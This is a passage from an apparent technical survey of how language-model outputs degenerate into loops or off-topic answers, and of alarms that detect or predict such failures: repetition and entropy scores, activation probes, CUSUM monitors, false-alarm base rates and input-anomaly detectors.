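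The table shows how much inserted text it took to reach each outcome in half of the runs. The model could see either the last 12,000 characters or the whole history.

| Outcome | Last 12,000 characters | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Final cluster is different | About 40 tokens | – |
| Moved at once, and still outside the original cluster at the end | Not reached (36% with 400 tokens) | About 400 tokens |
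| Moved at once, and still in the same new cluster at the end | Not reached (about 16%) | Roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens |

The figure of 40 tokens, about two sentences, may make the loop look easier to redirect than it is, because two undisturbed runs from the same starting text also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Those runs differed only because the model picks tokens at random. Even a loop that strongly favours one cluster can produce this rate. If every run has a 77% chance of ending in cluster A and otherwise ends in B, two runs will end in different clusters in $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23$, or about 35%, of cases.

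Kaplanski therefore recommends measuring this chance rate, here 35%, and subtracting it. The share of disturbed runs that switched levelled off near 67%, so the inserted text accounted for at most about 32 percentage points. Inserting off-topic text produced switches in only 22% to 26% of runs, no more than chance. What the subtraction means is somewhat unclear, because the study defines a switch in one place as a difference from an undisturbed twin run and in another as a difference from the same run before the insertion. Subtracting 35% is correct only under the first definition.

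How the loop stores its text matters even more. Nearly all loops switched in versions where each new output replaced everything before it, but mainly because the inserted text became the entire next input. When Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step without saving it, only 12% to 32% of loops switched.

The results for lasting change are similarly hard to interpret. With limited memory, the inserted text drops out of view within 10 to 15 steps, and most loops then fail to stay in the new cluster. With the whole history, the model can still read the inserted text at the end of the run. If a loop stays in its new cluster, the inserted text may be keeping it there, rather than the model's own later output. A cleaner test would delete the inserted text after the loop had moved, keep everything the model wrote afterwards, and check whether the loop returned to its old cluster.

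## Alarms that detect or predict a failing response

Developers who cannot prevent these failures can try to catch them automatically at one of three times. *Response classification* checks a finished response for failure. *Failure detection* identifies a failure while the model is still writing. *Early warning* predicts a failure before its onset, which is the first token of the failure. Suppose a model starts to loop at token 800 and, unless stopped, will run to a limit of 4,096 tokens. An alarm at token 4,096 only labels a response that is already useless. An alarm at token 900 saves most of the wasted computation, and one at token 700 leaves time to steer the model away from the loop.

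An evaluation that ignores timing can make an alarm look much more useful than it is. De Negri and colleagues cite a hospital example, the Epic Sepsis Model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 on those made before staff had ordered the usual tests or treatment. Part of its apparent skill probably came from reacting to what staff already suspected.

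### What alarms measure

The simplest alarms measure repetition in the text. A common score is the share of $n$-token sequences in a recent stretch of text that repeat an earlier one:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-token sequences}}{\text{number of } n\text{-token sequences}}.$$

Treating each word as a token, "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" contains eight two-token sequences, five of which repeat an earlier one, so it scores 5/8, or 0.625. A loop doesn't raise the score until the model starts its second pass, so the score can detect loops but not predict them. It also rises on healthy text such as code, or a search that checks one number after another. De Negri and colleagues suggest a sensible test for such cases, which is whether deleting every occurrence but the first would remove information the response needs.

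Other alarms use the model's confidence. The *entropy* of the next-token probabilities is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

The *entropy* of the model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The *perplexity* of a token is one divided by the probability the model gave it. Both fall when the model gets stuck in a loop, because each repetition makes the next one more probable, but they also fall when the model is confident for good reasons.

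Healthy assistant responses have very low entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a median of 0.02 per token for Llama 3.1 70B on its own chat responses, compared with 1.74 on web text. An entropy of 0.02 means that one token has a probability of about 99.7%, while 1.74 corresponds to about six equally likely tokens. A loop can hardly make the typical token more certain, so it stands out only when the certainty continues unbroken for a long stretch. De Negri and colleagues tested entropy alarms on the model Apertus, setting the threshold so that at most 1% of healthy responses could trigger an alarm. The alarm flagged 2% of the tokens in loops when it averaged entropy over 64 tokens, and 67% when it averaged over 256.

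Low perplexity can have several causes besides loops. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had a Pythia model continue Wikipedia passages on four technical topics. They collected 4,701 six-token stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 90%. About 41% of these stretches occurred word for word in the training data. Some of these matches appeared in only a handful of documents, and others were boilerplate such as licence terms. The rest of the stretches had no exact match, and even those that looked least probable out of context made sense. About a fifth of all the stretches repeated the prompt.

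Comparing a token's actual surprise with its expected surprise doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the model samples token $w_t$ with probability $p_t(w_t)$, the quantity

$$D_t = \log p_t(w_t) + H_t$$

averages zero, whatever the text. As Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, both terms are close to zero in a confident loop, so an alarm based on $D_t$ may never go off.

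A linear probe on the activations might detect signs of failure that are not yet visible in the text. It computes a weighted sum of one token's activations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Some probes, like the one that triggered rewrites in the endless sea story, only detect failures that have already started. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) reads the activations at paragraph breaks to detect whether a reasoning model is already looping, then cuts the text and has the model continue from there. On a set of hard science questions, such repetition took up more than 55% of the tokens.

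### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues tested whether probes can warn of a loop before it begins, using three assistants: Apertus 8B (a Swiss open model), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote ten randomly sampled responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts, mostly about maths, programming, medicine and following instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached the token limit, decided whether it had degenerated, and quoted the text where the loop began.

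Human reviewers checked these labels on the test prompts. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the failures but moved 8% to 26% of the onsets, depending on the model. In ten Apertus responses, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Without the correction, an alarm raised after one of these responses had already started looping could have counted as an early warning.

The researchers used separate prompts to set each alarm's threshold, choosing the lowest value at which no more than 5% of healthy responses set off the alarm. This *false-alarm budget* applies to whole responses, so it is stricter than a 5% limit per token. An alarm that went off by mistake on one token in 10,000 would interrupt about 5% of healthy 500-token responses, since $1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.049$.

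The usual score for response classification is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An alarm that goes off when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. It catches every failure because only loops that last until the limit count as failures, and only 0.1% to 0.2% of healthy responses get that far. If a share $c$ of healthy responses tie with the failing ones, the AUROC is $1 - c/2$, or 0.999 for $c = 0.2\%$. But this alarm is useless for early warning, because it goes off on the last token, typically 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began.

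De Negri and colleagues also showed that alarms with the same AUROC can differ greatly in timing. When they shuffled a probe's scores among the tokens of each response, the first alarm came before the onset in about 95% of loops. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the share fell to 1% or 2%. The AUROC was the same because it depends only on the highest score, not on where it occurs.

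The table shows the results with the 5% budget. The *frozen* probe reads the model's own activations. The *adapted* probe also trains small changes to the layers below it, so it needs a second pass through those layers. Each percentage is the share of detected loops in which the first alarm came before the onset.

| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test responses | 116 (3.2%) | 284 (7.8%) | 315 (8.6%) |
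| Median onset | Token 820 | Token 1,138 | Token 408 |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Repetition score | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Frozen probe, median first alarm | 172 tokens early | 137 tokens early | 108 tokens late |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Adapted probe, median first alarm | 232 tokens early | 182 tokens early | 44 tokens late |

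Only the probes warned much more often than random alarms did, and they warned before most loops only on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral they still caught 99% of the loops. Late alarms are also more useful than the table suggests. Mistral's loops typically ran for about 3,700 tokens, so stopping one 108 tokens after it began would avoid about 97% of the repetition. Early warning is mainly useful for rescuing the answer.

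The probes may have learned partly to recognise long responses. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so running past that point is itself a sign of looping. Mistral's loops begin much earlier, which could help explain why its probes gave so little warning. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge the role of length, but their comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of tokens well short of the limit. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much the probes add to a token count.

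On competitive programming and medical reasoning prompts, which the probes were not trained on, the frozen probes warned before only 46% of the loops on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Their false-alarm rate also fell to about 0.3%, so the old thresholds were effectively stricter for these prompts. The early-warning rates are close to those of the same probes on familiar prompts with a 1% false-alarm budget (43%, 18% and 8%). Resetting the thresholds for each kind of prompt might restore some of the warnings.

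The adapted probes' results varied even more. Llama's probe warned before 95% of its 73 programming loops but only 2% of its 60 medical loops. Apertus's probe warned before all 24 loops, with a median lead of 632 tokens. Those loops typically began around token 656, so the probe apparently flagged many of the failing responses almost as soon as they started. It may have been responding to something about the prompt rather than a developing loop, but 24 responses, possibly from only a few prompts, are too few to tell.

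### An earlier loop predictor

Months before this work, Duan and colleagues built an alarm for statement loops, in which a reasoning model repeats whole sentences. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and had a linear classifier produce a score $x_i$, which is positive when the sentence looks like part of a loop. The alarm keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

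$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r).$$

The constant $r$ is the average score of healthy text, so only scores above it increase the total. With $r = 0$, the scores −1, 2, −3, 1, 1, 1 give totals of 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3. The total crosses a threshold of 2.5 after the three moderate scores in a row, but not after the isolated high score. To further guard against brief spikes, the alarm goes off only if the total stays above the threshold for several consecutive sentences.

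Across eight reasoning models, the alarm went off before 64% to 76% of loops, on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of loop-free responses. Acting on every alarm would therefore interrupt about a quarter to a third of these responses, although Duan and colleagues call the false-alarm rate low. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger it, the alarm caught 72% to 86% of loops early but also went off in 40% to 62% of loop-free responses.

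These leads are about ten times as long as those of De Negri and colleagues, but the older alarm isn't necessarily better. Duan and colleagues date the start of a loop to the first repeated wording, so an alarm counts as early even if the model is already restating the same ideas in new words. De Negri and colleagues date it to the first token of the first pass through the loop, before anything has repeated. Tolerating more false alarms also lengthens the lead. When De Negri and colleagues raised their false-alarm budget from 5% to 10%, the frozen probe's median lead on Llama grew from 137 to 368 tokens.

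### How many alarms are real

Even a good alarm is wrong most of the time if failures are rare. Suppose that 3% of responses fail, and that an alarm detects 95% of the failures and goes off in 5% of healthy responses. Out of 1,000 responses, 30 fail and the alarm catches 28.5 of them on average. It also goes off in 48.5 of the 970 healthy ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.95}{0.03 \times 0.95 + 0.97 \times 0.05} = \frac{28.5}{77} \approx 37\%.$$

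A stricter threshold raises this share but delays the alarms. The table shows the trade-off for the frozen probe on Apertus, where 3.2% of test responses failed. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| False-alarm budget | False alarms on the test set | Loops with an alarm before the onset | Median first alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 43% | 38 tokens late | 70% |
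| 5% | 5.6% | 66% | 172 tokens early | 37% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 75% | 253 tokens early | 24% |

Duan and colleagues tested their alarm on sets in which half of the responses looped, which hides how often the alarm would be wrong when loops are rare. If only 3% of responses looped, their published rates imply that 6% to 9% of the early alarms would be correct. The alarm makes more sense for tasks that often cause loops, such as the puzzles they designed to cause them.

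Whether a developer can accept so many false alarms depends on what each one triggers. Stopping the response loses a good answer, while having the model redo part of it may use only some extra tokens. Ettifouri and colleagues tried the second approach on a compressed reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their alarm combines entropy, repetition and sudden changes in confidence. When it goes off, the model returns to an earlier point and continues under rules that discourage repetition.

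In a test on 500 maths problems, each run three times, the alarm went off in 339 of the 1,500 runs. The intervention turned 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones, and left the other 258 as right or wrong as before. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4%. Interventions at random points did not raise accuracy, so the timing of the alarm probably helped. On a harder set of problems, the alarm went off in 69 of 1,500 runs, and the intervention corrected two answers and made three right answers wrong. Having the model solve each problem in the first set five times and taking the most common answer gave 70.0% accuracy, but used nearly five times as many tokens.

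### Signs that the input is unusual

An alarm could also examine the prompt and go off before the model writes anything. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built one with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers expected unfamiliar text to activate more features, especially rare ones, and to be harder to rewrite accurately. Their *energy score* combines both signs:

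$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for a token, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data. The second term adds up the strengths $z_i$ of the active features, weighted by their rarity. The weight depends on $p_i$, the share of training examples in which the feature is active, and is about 4.6 when $p_i$ is 1% and zero when it is 50%.

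The score was tested on a small GPT-2 model trained only on clean children's stories, so that any typo would be unfamiliar. With one typo in 80% of the words, the AUROC for telling damaged stories from clean ones was 0.999. A threshold two standard deviations above the clean average caught 99.8% of the damaged stories and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. With typos in 20% of the words, the AUROC fell to 0.815, still better than entropy (0.573) or a standard measure of distance from the usual activations (0.762).

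These results may not carry over to large models, which have seen plenty of typos in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in exam questions also activated extra features, but the researchers give no detection rates for them. A classifier based on the number of extra features separated successful from unsuccessful *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) with 68% accuracy.

The energy score also rises when text is unfamiliar, even if it is undamaged. Clean stories scored 528 on average and stories with typos in half of the words scored 569, but undamaged Shakespeare scored 600. Even correctly detected damage is a weak predictor of a failing response. GPT-4o mini still answered 69% of the exam questions correctly when 75% of their words contained a typo, so an alarm that predicted failure on every such question would usually be wrong.

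Models also seem to compute a measure of surprise internally. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a signal in Llama 3.1 70B that tracks how improbable the latest input token was under the model's own prediction. Changing this signal changed the entropy of the output. An alarm could use the signal to detect garbled prompts, but models generally assign lower probability to text by others than to their own, so the alarm's threshold would have to be set using ordinary user messages.

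A simpler idea is to ask the model whether something is wrong. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested this on eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). They left the text intact and disturbed the activations for one sentence, either by adding Gaussian noise or by *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. When asked which of two sentences in the prompt had been disturbed, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more at suitable noise or dropout strengths, and most reached 100%.

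The models did worse at judging a single sentence with nothing to compare it to. When there was no disturbance, they wrongly reported one at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 96% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did worse. The disturbed models still mostly answered "no" to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbances didn't simply make them answer "yes" to everything.

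Such self-reports are unlikely to be a good alarm for badly damaged prompts. Fornasiere and colleagues kept the noise weak enough that the models could still answer easy questions with at least 95% accuracy. Under the heavy noise that made Ouro models write palindrome programs, a model could hardly answer a question about the noise either. Even a model that reports a problem may continue anyway, as several did after describing a string of random characters as unreadable.

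### Fluent answers to the wrong question

Repetition scores should miss most detached outputs. For example, Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to an encoded request about attacking a database, and the recipe was presumably no more repetitive than any other. Entropy probably misses such responses too, because a model usually assigns high probability to fluent text it has generated. There is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on loops to detect them either, though De Negri and colleagues expect their evaluation to work for any failure with a clear onset.

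When a response is detached from the start, any early warning has to come from the prompt. De Negri and colleagues cite work in which probes on a prompt's activations predicted some failures, such as answers in the wrong format, before the model wrote anything. A probe could in principle learn to predict misreadings in the same way, from examples of prompts that the model read correctly and prompts that it misread.

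An alarm for unusual inputs would be less precise, since it would flag encoded prompts whether or not the model could read them. Flagging every encoded prompt would nearly always be right for Mistral 7B, which misread nearly all of Maddula's encoded requests, but usually wrong for Gemma 2 9B, which misread only a small share of them.

The most direct check is to have a second model judge whether the response addresses the prompt. This should work well for typos and for long responses that drift off topic. It is less useful for encoded text, because the second model has to decode the prompt correctly to detect a mismatch, and if it can do that, it could give the decoded prompt to the first model instead.

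Generating several responses and comparing them avoids this difficulty. If a model can't recover the prompt, its answers should vary from one run to the next, as Whisper's invented text did. This method takes more compute, and it fails when the model has a strong default response, since stock output looks consistent across runs. A phrase list like the ones for Whisper could catch some of that output, but it would also flag correct refusals.

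An alarm inside the model could track how much the response draws on each part of the prompt. In the translation system that Xu, Agrawal and colleagues studied, this pattern differed between normal and detached translations. If chat models behave similarly, the alarm could detect a detached response without using a second model or decoding the prompt. It would need testing on short refusals and requests for clarification, which may also draw little on the prompt's details even when they are the right reply.
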